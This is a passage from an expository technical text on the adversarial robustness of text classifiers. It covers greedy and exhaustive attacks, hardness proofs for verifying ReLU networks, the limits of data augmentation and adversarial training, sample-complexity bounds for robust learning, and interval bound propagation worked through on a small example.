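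Greedy search can still be a good attack when submodularity fails. On 100 images, Moon and colleagues found that it generally reached losses comparable to those of a strong gradient-based attack. But two attacks that reach similar losses can both fall short of the maximum. In exhaustive checks by Huang and colleagues, accuracy under attack overstated the robust accuracy of ordinarily trained networks by 1.5 points for up to three synonym swaps and by 26.2 points for up to three typing errors. Interactions between changes may not fully explain the larger gap for typing errors, because the sets of typing errors were also much larger.

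### From a greedy search to a certificate

If f is submodular, a greedy search that finds no error can still prove something. The certificate below is a derivation from the 63% guarantee, not a result reported in these papers. Let f(S) be the largest fall in the score, so that making no changes gives a fall of zero. If greedy search achieves a fall of G, then

largest possible fall ≤ e/(e − 1) × G ≈ 1.58 × G

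For small budgets the factor is lower, at 1.33 for k = 2 and 1.42 for k = 3. Suppose a review scores 2.0, and a greedy search with three changes lowers the score by 1.2. Then no three changes can lower it by more than about 1.71, which is less than 2.0, so the review is certified. If the search had lowered the score by 1.5, the bound would be 2.13, which is more than 2.0. The search would not have found an error, but the bound could not rule one out.

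Submodularity also gives an upper bound that takes less computation. Changing a position adds no more to the fall in an altered text than in the original, so the sum of the k largest single-position falls is at least the true maximum. For a 200-word text with four replacements per word, measuring the single-position falls takes 800 runs beyond the one on the original, without maximising over combinations of replacements.

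Both bounds need a proof that f is submodular for the particular network and input. Without one, greedy search can only be used as an attack. Measured gains can disprove submodularity but can't prove it unless they cover every relevant set. In the "tender" and "comic" network, greedy search with two changes lowers the score by 0.2. The largest possible fall would then be 0.27 by the greedy bound and 0.2 by the single-position bound. Both are well below the original score of 1.0, so either would certify the review as robust, even though *a tender and comic film* scores −0.5.

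## What has been proved about the hardness of the general case?

Computer scientists show that a problem is hard by reduction. They take a problem known to be NP-hard and translate every case of it into a case of the new problem. If the translation is fast, a fast algorithm for the new problem would also solve the old one quickly. A graph problem is a good starting point for a reduction to the budget adversary's problem, which is to find the fewest changes that alter a network's answer.

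### From a graph to a network

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, each of which joins two vertices. The vertex cover problem is to choose as few vertices as possible so that every edge has at least one chosen endpoint. A triangle needs two, because each vertex touches only two of the three edges. The problem is NP-hard for graphs in general.

To turn a graph into a network, give the network one input per vertex, equal to 1 if a guard stands there and 0 if not. Then add one hidden unit per edge. For the edge between vertices u and v, the unit computes

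h = ReLU(1 − xᵤ − xᵥ)

This is 1 if both ends are empty and 0 if either has a guard, so 1 − h acts as a logical "or". The output then requires every edge to have a guard:

score = ½ − (the sum of h over all edges)

A single unwatched edge makes the score negative. The network therefore answers "yes" when the guards cover every edge and "no" otherwise. For the triangle:

| Inputs switched on | Unwatched edges | Score | Answer |
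|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | −2.5 | no |
| any one | 1 | −0.5 | no |
| any two | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| all three | 0 | 0.5 | yes |

Starting from all zeros, the adversary needs two flips to change the answer, which is also the size of the triangle's smallest vertex cover. The two numbers are equal for every graph with at least one edge, and the network needs only one hidden unit per edge. A fast algorithm for finding the fewest flips would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly.

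*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* uses this reduction to prove the problem NP-hard for multilayer networks, but it builds the network with a general method for converting logic circuits instead of the shorter construction above. The problem is also in NP, so it is NP-complete.

The graph networks also show that the exact problem can be hard even when returns diminish. A guard added later never covers more new edges than it would have covered if added first, so the number of covered edges is submodular. Choosing k guards greedily therefore covers at least 63% as many edges as the best k guards could. But a complete verifier would have to decide whether k guards can cover all the edges, which is NP-hard.

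### Easier models and harder questions

The same paper covers four questions about three kinds of classifier with yes-or-no inputs. One kind is the free binary decision diagram, which is like a decision tree whose branches can rejoin, as long as no path tests the same feature twice.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes alter the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
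| If the adversary can't touch certain positions, is the answer safe? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k positions whose protection makes the answer safe? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many versions receive the answer "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" answer has short evidence, such as whether an input is robust. The class #P contains counting problems, and specialists believe the hardest of these are harder than any problem in NP. So for a perceptron, the worst version is easy to find, but the exact number of harmful versions is hard to compute. The paper also proves that a fast algorithm can approximate this number for perceptrons but that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can do so for multilayer networks.

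The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that would be in NP if a computer could answer any NP question in a single step. It arises when one choice has to work against every possible response. For example, checking a proposed set of positions to protect would mean confirming that no change to the other positions causes a failure.

In robust training, the trainer chooses the weights and an adversary then chooses a change to the input. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-hard, while ensuring its robustness at training time is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even for a single example. If Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP, as most specialists believe, the defender's problem is harder than the attacker's in the worst case.

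### Approximate answers

An estimate of the number of flips might be enough for a verifier. For the graph networks, a simple method gives an estimate within a factor of two. It picks any uncovered edge, adds both ends to the cover, and repeats until every edge is covered. Every cover must include at least one end of each edge picked, so this method never uses more than twice the minimum number of vertices.

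Set cover is a more general problem that has no such shortcut. The task is to choose as few sets as possible from an overlapping collection so that together they contain every element. The network needs one input per set and one hidden unit per element. Each hidden unit switches off once any chosen set contains its element. Vertex cover is the special case in which every element belongs to exactly two sets.

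In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use this network to prove that the smallest number of flips is hard even to approximate in general. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the minimum, where n is the number of hidden units and o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows. For 10,000 hidden units, ln n is about 9.2, so on some networks any fast verifier must certify a budget several times smaller than the true one.

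The proof needs an extra step when inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. In the triangle network, setting all three inputs to ½ switches off every hidden unit and changes the answer. The L1 distortion, the total size of all the changes, is then only 1.5, compared with 2 for two full flips. Weng and colleagues prevent this by adding units that respond only when an input is nearly 1. If there are d sets, an input must exceed 1 − 1/d to count as chosen. They state the same factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n for this version. In their proof, though, n is the number of elements, and the network also needs units for the sets, so a strict count of units may reduce the constant in front of the logarithm but not the logarithmic growth.

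They also derive a stronger statement about running time, but it depends on the disputed Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### Small budgets

For a fixed budget k, trying every combination takes time that grows roughly as nᵏ. This is polynomial in n, but the exponent rises with k.

Vertex cover has a much faster algorithm. It picks an edge with no guard at either end. At least one end must have a guard, so the algorithm tries each in turn, and for each choice it moves on to another unguarded edge. After k guards there are at most 2ᵏ branches, or 1,024 for a budget of ten, however large the graph is. Problems like this, which can be solved in time f(k) × (a polynomial in n), where f depends only on the budget k, are called fixed-parameter tractable.

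A small change to the network seems to remove this advantage. In the altered network, which is not from the papers, each edge unit computes ReLU(xᵤ + xᵥ − 1), which is 1 only if both ends are on. The network answers "yes" when at least k(k − 1)/2 of these units are on. Starting from all zeros, a budget of k flips can change the answer only if the k chosen vertices are all joined to one another, forming a clique. With a budget of ten, all 45 pairs must be joined. Specialists widely believe that finding a clique of size k is not fixed-parameter tractable. If they are right, no algorithm for networks in general can avoid a running time whose exponent grows with the budget.

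The fewest-changes problem may get harder as networks get deeper. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* places the problem, for networks of different depths, in a hierarchy of problems with a small parameter. When the weights have few digits, the problem for networks with 3t + 3 layers is hard for level t and belongs to level 3t + 7. If all the levels are distinct, as specialists assume, the problem is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36.

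### Convex classifiers

A classifier can be hard to attack or verify even when its score is convex, meaning that the score's graph never bends downwards. Convex functions are usually easy to minimise, but the adversary wants to maximise. For example, the clique network's score is convex, since it is a sum of ReLU terms, but its worst case is still hard to find.

Lei and colleagues prove that choosing the best word substitutions under a budget is NP-hard even for some convex classifiers. They reduce from subset sum, which asks whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target. The following example shows how convexity can fail to help, though it is not necessarily their construction. Take the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and the target 8, and let xᵢ be 1 if the adversary replaces word i. The score

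−(3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ − 8)²

reaches its maximum of 0 only when the chosen numbers add up to 8, as 3 and 5 do. This function is not convex, but adding

70 × (x₁² − x₁ + x₂² − x₂ + x₃² − x₃)

makes it so, because 70 is 3² + 5² + 6². The added term is zero whenever every xᵢ is 0 or 1, so it doesn't alter the score of any text the adversary can produce.

Subset sum is difficult only when the numbers are long, because a table of all reachable totals solves it quickly when they are small. The graph reductions don't have this limitation because their networks need only small weights.

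### Changing every input a little

An adversary who can change any number of inputs can defeat the graph networks by switching every input on. To show that the unlimited case is also hard in general, researchers start from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds.

In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Katz and colleagues argued by reduction from 3-SAT that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found flaws in both halves of the proof but saw no reason to doubt its conclusion.

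One flaw concerned the inputs, which can take any value, while 3-SAT needs variables that are either true or false. Katz and colleagues added a unit that was supposed to detect values far from both 0 and 1. For a small constant ε, it computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), and the proof relied on the result lying between 0 and ε only when x was close to 0 or 1. But x = 2ε also gives 0. Sälzer and Lange replaced the unit with

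ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which equals |x − ½| − ½ and is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues repaired this step in a later version, in a slightly different way.

The other flaw concerned membership in NP. The original argument was to guess a harmful input and run the network on it, but a real-valued input might have infinitely many digits, and evidence in NP must be short. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLU units are on and which are off. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, can find a suitable input or rule one out in polynomial time. The same reasoning also supplies the limit on digits that the original argument lacked.

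They also prove that one hidden layer is enough for NP-hardness. For n variables, each represented by an input between 0 and 1, their network computes

output = (the sum of |xᵢ − ½| over all variables) − (the sum of the penalties over all clauses)

The penalty for "A or B or not C" is ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Each term |xᵢ − ½| is at most ½, which it reaches only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. The output can therefore reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and no clause fails, so finding the largest output would show whether all the clauses can hold at once.

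This can be restated as a robustness question. The input is a grey image in which every pixel has the value ½ and can move up or down by as much as ½. The original output is 0, and the adversary succeeds by raising it to n/2.

Sälzer and Lange show that verification remains NP-hard even when all weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number, whichever two numbers are chosen, so the difficulty does not depend on unusual weights.

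### Four inputs and many layers

Sälzer and Lange left open whether fixing the number of inputs would make verification easy. It does for networks with one hidden layer. Each ReLU unit divides the input space along a flat boundary, and the network is linear within each resulting region, so a verifier could in principle check the regions one at a time. With four inputs, 300 units create at most about 335 million regions. For any fixed number of inputs, the number of regions grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of units.

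More layers remove this protection. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks with four inputs and at most four units in each hidden layer. Their method stores a string of zeros and ones as a single base-4 number, with the digit 1 for each zero and 3 for each one. For example, 0110 becomes 0.1331. Multiplying by 4 brings the next digit to the front, where later layers can read it. A longer puzzle therefore needs more layers but no more inputs. One of the four coordinates records whether any digit read so far was invalid, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing a number that doesn't encode a string.

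This construction relies on inputs with many digits. Four pixels with 256 possible values each can form only about 4.3 billion combinations, and a computer could try them all. A text with four changeable words, each with a short list of replacements, has far fewer. So for discrete inputs, the difficulty still depends on how many positions can change.

Bournez and colleagues also prove that approximating the worst output to within any error below ¼ is NP-hard for these narrow networks. With six units per layer, a version of the problem that tolerates small errors is NP-complete for most common smooth activation functions. Bournez and colleagues do not extend their theorems to softmax or attention, the operations that distinguish the transformers behind today's language models, and they name that extension as an open problem.

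### Hard networks and trained networks

All these theorems show that no fast algorithm can be right about every network unless P = NP, but they leave open how hard any particular trained network is to verify. Even some of the graph networks are easy to verify. If the vertices fall into two groups and every edge runs from one group to the other, a well-known polynomial-time algorithm finds the smallest vertex cover.

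Sälzer and Lange's argument for membership in NP suggests why a trained network may be manageable too. A network with 300 ReLU units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on/off patterns. But if the allowed changes are small, many units may stay on, or stay off, for every allowed input. If only 20 units can switch, 2²⁰ patterns remain, or about a million, and linear programming can handle each one. Bournez and colleagues say the number of switchable units governs complete verifiers in practice, and they call for a theory of how hardness depends on it.

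In practice, verifiers also do much better than the worst case. Weng and colleagues report that Reluplex could take a few hours to verify one input for a network with 300 hidden units, which is slow but far less than 10⁹⁰ steps. On small networks, their fast methods certified distances within a factor of two to three of the exact values that Reluplex found. These results do not test their theorem directly, because the tests measured the largest change to any single input position and the theorem concerns the total change. Bournez and colleagues also caution that their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how verifiers behave on trained networks.

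None of this proves that trained networks are easy to verify. Training does not optimize for that, and a larger perturbation set lets more units switch on or off.

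## Why can training on changed examples not ensure robustness?

Data augmentation trains a classifier on copies of texts with words swapped for synonyms, giving each copy its original's label. This often helps the classifier ignore such swaps, but a training set can hold only a tiny part of most perturbation sets, and correct answers on that part don't prove anything about the rest.

### How much a sample covers

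Suppose ten positions in a review can each hold any of five words, and the classifier errs on only one combination of these words. A copy drawn uniformly at random has about a one in ten million chance of containing that combination. Errors that depend on fewer words turn up much more often. The table gives the chance that at least one random copy of a review contains all the words an error depends on.

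| Words the error depends on | With 4 copies | With 64 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 15% | 93% |
| 3 | 3% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.00004% | 0.0007% |

Augmentation can correct errors that depend on one or two words, because the copies soon include examples of them. Each additional word that an error depends on multiplies the number of copies needed by five.

Training doesn't have to include every combination if the classifier can generalise from the ones it does include. For a classifier that adds up one number per word, about 30 copies would probably show every choice at every position, and getting those 50 numbers right would make the classifier correct on all 9,765,625 versions. Fitting every sampled version doesn't guarantee this for a network with hidden layers, because the network can still contain a hidden unit that responds to one combination outside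 the sample.

Training also puts little pressure on the network to remove that unit. Augmentation lowers the average loss over the copies, while robustness depends on the largest loss. If the loss is 5 on the one bad version and close to zero on all the others, the average over the whole perturbation set is about half a millionth, but the robust loss is 5.

Random testing after training can't ensure robustness either. If a model makes no errors on a million random versions of the median IMDB review, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 × 10²⁵ of the review's 10³¹ versions cause an error.

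Uniform sampling also rarely produces copies with only a few changes when the text is long. In a 200-word text with five choices per word, nearly every draw changes between 140 and 180 words. Copies with just two or three words replaced almost never appear, though an adversary is free to choose one.

### Long reviews and short sentences

Jia and colleagues added four copies of each training example, with random substitutions, and trained their networks in the ordinary way. They applied their language-model filter only at test time, so the networks trained on a wider range of substitutions than the attack could use. Besides film reviews, they used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the adversary may change only the second sentence.

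Accuracy under the genetic attack, in percent:

| Collection and network | Standard training | Data augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words (ignores word order) | 9.6 | 34.6 |
| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9 | 35.2 |
| IMDB, recurrent | 6.9 | 33.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 | 68.5 |
| SNLI, attention (compares words across the pair) | 40.3 | 70.8 |

Augmentation added 25 to 31 points everywhere, but the attack had done far more damage on the long reviews. Augmentation recovered only about a third of the accuracy the convolutional network had lost on those reviews, where the network got 89% of unchanged examples right after standard training. It recovered about two thirds of what the bag-of-words network had lost on SNLI, where that network got 83% of unchanged pairs right.

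Length is the most likely reason. A review can have hundreds of words, so the attack can combine changes at many more positions, and the four copies cover a much smaller share of the possible combinations. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, though, because the two collections also differ in task and number of classes.

When Jia and colleagues varied the number of changed copies per review from 1 to 64, accuracy under attack rose somewhat but never became high, whereas certified training brought the same type of network to 75.0%. This is roughly consistent with the coverage argument. Each further word multiplies the number of combinations by five, so a sixteenfold increase from 4 copies to 64 extends coverage by less than two words.

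The errors support the same conclusion. With standard training, a tiny change was enough to make the network misclassify some reviews. It correctly called one review negative when the writer had "found" a worse movie, but called it positive when "found" was replaced with "discovered". In other cases the attack changed as many as 15 words. Augmentation did not prevent the errors with many changed words, while certified training nearly eliminated them. The number of changed words is only an upper limit on how many words an error depends on, because an attack may also change words that have no effect.

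The augmented network's confidence also didn't show which correct answers the attack could change. In 87% of the cases where the attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the network had given the correct class a probability above 70% on the original review.

Interval bounds certified at most 7.7% of inputs for any of the augmented networks, so it is unknown how many of their correct answers would stay correct under every allowed change.

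### Training against a search

Adversarial training replaces the random copies with the results of an attack, which brings training much closer to the right goal of minimizing the largest loss rather than the average. But it needs a search for every example at every step, which is why Jia and colleagues left it out. Their genetic attack took over three hours on 1,000 reviews. At that speed, one pass through 20,000 training reviews would take over 60 hours, and training usually needs several passes.

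In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) made the search fast enough to run during training. Their attack, BFF, hides one word at a time to find the position that matters most, then tries replacements only there. With 100 replaceable words and four replacements each, one step takes about 104 runs of the classifier instead of 400. BFF also stores the partly altered texts it has passed over, so it can return to one if the most promising series of changes fails. During training, it could run the classifier up to 1,000 times per text.

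They compared searching at every training step with a more common method that takes less computation. The trainer attacks a finished network once, adds the resulting texts to the training data and trains a new network. The table shows BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews in their experiments, measured against both BFF and the older attack TextFooler.

| Training data | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
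|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 41.2% | 1× |
| 12 random copies of each review | 60.1% | 11.5× |
| TextFooler, run once | 49.0% | 56× |
| BFF, run once | 54.3% | 60× |
| TextFooler, at every step | 67.4% | 58× |
| BFF, at every step | 78.9% | 271× |

(The figures are not comparable with those of Jia and colleagues, who let the adversary change every word. Here it could change at most a tenth of them.)

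Searching once for changes that fool the network, then training on the results, did worse than adding randomly changed copies and took about five times as long. The search found the errors of a network that was then discarded, and the new network could make different ones. Retraining on TextFooler's texts even lowered accuracy on randomly sampled versions from 73.1% to 67.7%. Searching at every training step avoids this problem because it attacks the current network.

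Training on changed examples still depends on how good the search for those examples is. The network trained against TextFooler at every step scored 84.2% under TextFooler but only 69.7% under BFF. Testing it only with TextFooler would have missed errors on at least 14.5% of the reviews. The network trained against BFF did better, scoring 79.0% under BFF and 81.9% under a genetic attack, but a stronger search could lower those scores too, as exhaustive checking did for the adversarially trained network of Huang and colleagues.

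Ivgi and Berant also trained classifiers on much shorter texts, sentences and phrases from film reviews that averaged nine words. A limit of one tenth allows a single change in a text of that length, which leaves seven or eight versions given the average numbers of replaceable words and synonyms. Twelve random copies will usually include most of these. As one would expect, random copies did nearly as well as the best search, with 84.2% against 85.3%. On the long reviews, the best search led by almost 19 points.

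Yet even on the short texts, the best network's accuracy fell from 91.7% on unchanged inputs to 85.3% under attack. Its training could cover almost every version of the training texts, but the test texts were new. So even a perfect search during training would not guarantee robustness on new inputs.

These measurements are from 2021 and provide little evidence about how much adversarial training would help a current model. Later research on word substitutions includes work on certificates, such as *S-GBT* (2026).

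### When the correct answer can change

How many examples would a learner need if computing time were no object? The answer depends on what counts as a robust error. Let c be the rule that gives the correct answer to every input, h the classifier that the learner produces, and B(x) the perturbation set of x. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, distinguish two notions of robust risk:

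constant-in-the-ball risk = probability that h(z) ≠ c(x) for some z in B(x)

exact-in-the-ball risk = probability that h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in B(x)

The constant version compares every answer with c(x), the correct label of the original input x. Certificates for synonym swaps use this version. The exact version compares each answer with c(z), the correct label of the changed input z, which may differ from c(x). When every allowed change preserves the label, c(z) equals c(x) throughout the perturbation set, so the two risks are the same.

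The exact-in-the-ball and constant-in-the-ball notions of robustness can give different results near the border between classes. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, gives the example of a handwritten 3 that a few strokes turn into an 8. A classifier that then answers "8" is right under the exact notion but wrong under the constant one. Even the correct rule can fail under the constant notion. If the correct answer is whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd, flipping one bit always changes it, so the correct rule has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100%, even though its exact-in-the-ball risk is always zero.

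Under the exact notion, the learner has to know the correct answers around each training example, but the training data doesn't contain them. Suppose the first two bits of every input in the data are equal. The rules "answer yes if bit 1 is on" and "answer yes if bit 2 is on" then agree on every example, however many the learner sees. Flipping either bit makes the rules disagree, and no classifier can match both on the changed input. Gourdeau and colleagues extend this argument to show that no class of rules beyond the most trivial can be learned efficiently in this robust sense without assumptions about where the data comes from, even if the adversary can flip only one bit.

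### Two rules that 100,000 examples cannot separate

That example depends on an oddly arranged data source, but the same thing can happen when every bit is an independent fair coin toss and the rules are very simple, such as monotone conjunctions. A monotone conjunction answers "yes" exactly when all the bits on some list are 1, like a filter that flags a message only if it contains every word on a list. Ordinary learning of such rules takes a number of examples proportional to n, the number of bits.

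In one example, each input has 100 bits. Rule A answers "yes" when bits 1 to 20 are all 1, and rule B answers "yes" when bits 21 to 40 are all 1. A coin toss decides which rule is correct, and the learner then receives 100,000 random inputs with their correct answers.

A random input satisfies rule A with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and likewise for rule B. The chance that none of the 100,000 inputs satisfies either rule is

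(1 − 2⁻²⁰)^200,000 ≈ 0.83

In that case every answer the learner receives is "no", whichever rule is correct, so the data doesn't reveal the result of the coin toss. This hardly matters for average accuracy, since a classifier that always answers "no" is wrong on only one input in a million.

The result changes if an adversary can flip up to ten bits. At least half of all inputs have ten or more 1s among bits 21 to 40. On each of these, the adversary can switch on the missing bits (at most ten), so that rule B outputs "yes". Bits 1 to 20 have not changed, so rule A still outputs "no", except on the rare inputs that already satisfied it. The adversary can therefore make the rules disagree on almost half of all inputs or more, and the proof needs only this lower bound. The actual share is about 59%, or 83% if the adversary may also satisfy rule A while leaving rule B unsatisfied.

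Wherever the rules disagree, any classifier contradicts one of them, so its exact-in-the-ball risks under rule A and rule B add up to nearly ½ or more, and their average is nearly ¼ or more. Since the data is uninformative with probability 0.83, the learner's expected risk is at least about 0.2. This bound holds for any amount of computing power and any kind of classifier, so a larger neural network could not get below it.

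Data augmentation would make matters worse, because copying the label "no" onto every version of an input within ten flips would teach the classifier to answer "no" on inputs where the correct rule gives "yes".

### How the number of examples grows with the budget

With rules of 20 bits, the learner needs about 363,000 examples for an even chance of seeing at least one "yes" from either rule. If we keep the rules twice as long as the budget, each extra flip in the budget adds two bits to each rule and quadruples the number of examples needed, which reaches about 380 billion for a budget of 20 flips.

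In 2019, Gourdeau and colleagues used this construction to find a threshold for monotone conjunctions. A polynomial number of random examples is enough if the budget grows no faster than a constant multiple of log n, written O(log n). If the budget eventually outgrows every such multiple, written ω(log n), no polynomial number is enough, even for uniformly random inputs. With n = 1,000 bits and a budget of k = 10 flips, about log₂ n, 4ᵏ is roughly a million, or n². With a budget of 32 flips, about √n, it is about 2 × 10¹⁹.

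The threshold falls there because an adversary who can flip only a few bits can rarely make a random input satisfy a long list. Suppose the adversary can flip ten bits but the rule requires 80 particular bits to be on. A random input has about 40 of them on, and ten flips are enough only if at least 70 are already on, which happens for about two inputs in a trillion. If the list is short, inputs that satisfy it appear often enough in the data for the learner to work out which bits it contains. The positive result also covers other data sources, as long as flipping one bit never changes an input's probability by more than a fixed factor.

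Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, turned the negative half into an explicit lower bound. For any constant κ below 2 and large enough inputs, robust learning of monotone conjunctions takes at least

2^(κk)

examples, where k is the budget. The bound carries over to every class of rules that includes monotone conjunctions, such as decision lists (chains of if-then tests) and linear classifiers.

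Learning a linear classifier that is robust in the exact sense can take exponentially many examples, even though finding the worst input to a known linear classifier under a budget takes little more than sorting a list of numbers. This bound on examples is separate from NP-hardness, which concerns the work of checking a known network.

The same paper proves that decision lists with tests of bounded length are learnable from polynomially many examples when the budget is log n. But even for the simplest lists and uniformly random inputs, the formula for the exponent of n gives 32 before constant factors. Gourdeau and colleagues ask whether a method designed for robustness could do much better, since theirs runs an ordinary learning algorithm to very high accuracy.

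### Learners that can ask questions

All these lower bounds assume a learner that receives only random examples. A learner that can query the label of any input can identify a monotone conjunction exactly. It starts from the input with every bit on, which is always labeled "yes", and switches off one bit at a time. If the label becomes "no", that bit is in the conjunction. For 100 bits this takes 100 queries, whereas 100,000 random examples were usually no help at all.

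The trick fails once a rule may also require some bits to be off, because no input is then sure to get a "yes". A given set of 20 bits has about a million on-off patterns, and each "no" rules out only one of them. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues prove in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) that, with a budget of k, learning such rules robustly takes at least 2ᵏ random examples and 2^(k−1) label questions, even when the inputs are uniformly random. A budget of 10 requires at least 1,024 examples and 512 questions, while a budget of 40 requires about 1.1 trillion examples and 550 billion questions.

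A more powerful kind of question does help. The learner proposes a classifier and asks whether it agrees with the correct rule on every input within a certain number of flips of a training example. If it doesn't, the learner gets an input where the two disagree. This amounts to adversarial training with a perfect attack and correct labels.

For monotone conjunctions, the learner starts with a list that requires every bit to be on. This list always contains every bit on the true list, so a counterexample can only be an input that the learner wrongly answers "no". The learner then removes every bit that is off in that input. Each counterexample removes at least one bit, so with 100 bits there can be at most 100 counterexamples. About 7,400 random examples are then enough for a 99% chance of a robust risk of at most 1%, whatever distribution the data comes from.

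This also explains why the exponential bounds don't contradict the result of Bubeck and colleagues that relatively few examples identify a robust classifier when one exists. A modest sample is enough if the learner can tell which classifiers make no robust errors around the examples. Under the exact notion, the learner can't determine this from the labels in the sample.

The search for changed examples during training must allow as many flips as the adversary can make. Suppose the only input in the data has every bit off, and the correct rule requires either the first k bits or the first k + 1 bits to be on. With fewer than k flips, both rules always answer "no", so a search that stops at k − 1 flips can't tell them apart, no matter how many times the learner repeats it. An adversary with k flips can turn on the first k bits, which gives an input where the two rules disagree. This data source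 is artificial, but Gourdeau and colleagues show that the problem affects a wide variety of rules when there are no assumptions about the data.

Synonym swaps are easier in one respect. When every allowed change preserves the label, the learner already knows the correct answer for each version. The exponential bounds for conjunctions then don't apply, because their proofs rely on changes that alter the correct answer. But the learner still has to find versions that its current classifier gets wrong, and an attack that always finds one if it exists may take too long to run.

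Robust learning can also be computationally hard even when the adversary's changes never alter the correct label. In a construction from the 2019 paper, each input of some hard learning task is written with every bit repeated three times, followed by one last bit that gives the correct answer. Ordinary learning is trivial, because a classifier can just read the last bit. An adversary who may flip one bit can falsify the last bit but cannot change the majority in any group of three, so the original input and its label are still recoverable. If the adversary may flip k bits, each bit is repeated 2k + 1 times instead. A robust classifier cannot rely on the last bit, so it must solve the original task, which by assumption no fast algorithm can learn. The number of examples required does not grow with k. Adding training copies with the last bit flipped would show the learner that the bit is unreliable,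 but would not give it a fast way to learn the task without it.

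## How can one calculation bound every combination at once?

Data augmentation and attacks both work on individual versions of a text, and most texts have too many versions to check one by one. Interval bound propagation instead calculates a lower and upper limit, across all versions, for every number the network computes, from the words to the final score. If the lower limit on the score still gives the right answer, the network is right on every version.

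### A box around each word

A network represents each word as a vector. Suppose a new classifier for *a warm and funny film* uses only two numbers per word and assigns (0, 0) to both "a" and "and".

| Position | Choices | Range of first number | Range of second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "warm" | warm (0.6, 0.2), tender (0.4, 0.3) | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| "funny" | funny (0.9, 0.1), amusing (0.5, 0.5), comic (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
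| "film" | film (0.1, 0.1), movie (0.1, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

At each position, the verifier records the smallest and largest value of each number in the possible word vectors. If we plot the three vectors for "funny", the two ranges form the smallest upright rectangle that contains them. Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the box works the same way.

The rectangle also contains points that don't correspond to any word. One of its corners is (0.3, 0.5), which combines the first number of "comic" with the second number of "amusing". The rectangle is therefore a relaxation, and its worst point may be worse than any word.

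### Through the layers

The classifier adds up the vectors to get two totals, s₁ and s₂, and then computes

h₁ = ReLU(s₁ − s₂ + 0.2)

h₂ = ReLU(2s₂ − 1)

score = h₁ − h₂ + 1.1

It answers "positive" if the score is above zero.

Apart from the ReLUs, every step here is affine, meaning that it multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and adds a constant. An affine step gives its highest output when every input with a positive weight is at its highest and every input with a negative weight is at its lowest. The same rule can be written with the midpoint and half-width of each range:

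output midpoint = sum of (weight × input midpoint) + constant

output half-width = sum of (size of weight × input half-width)

ReLU never falls as its input rises, so the verifier just applies it to both ends of the range.

| Value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| s₂ | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| s₁ − s₂ + 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 2s₂ − 1 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| h₁ | 0 | 1.4 |
| h₂ | 0 | 1.0 |
| score | 0.1 | 2.5 |

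The lower bound on the score is 0.1, which is above zero, so the verifier certifies the review. Running the classifier on all twelve versions shows that the true minimum is 0.3, for *a tender and amusing movie*. The bound is 0.2 too low because it includes the corner that matches no word. If the last constant were 0.9 instead of 1.1, the true minimum would be 0.1 and the bound would be −0.1, so the verifier could not certify the review even though the classifier would still be robust on it.

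A bound on the score also bounds the loss. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss for a positive review is log(1 + e^(−score)), which rises as the score falls. A score of at least 0.1 means a loss of at most 0.64, below the 0.69 at which the answer becomes wrong. The true worst loss is 0.55. With more than two classes, the verifier computes the loss from the lowest score of the correct class and the highest score of every other class.

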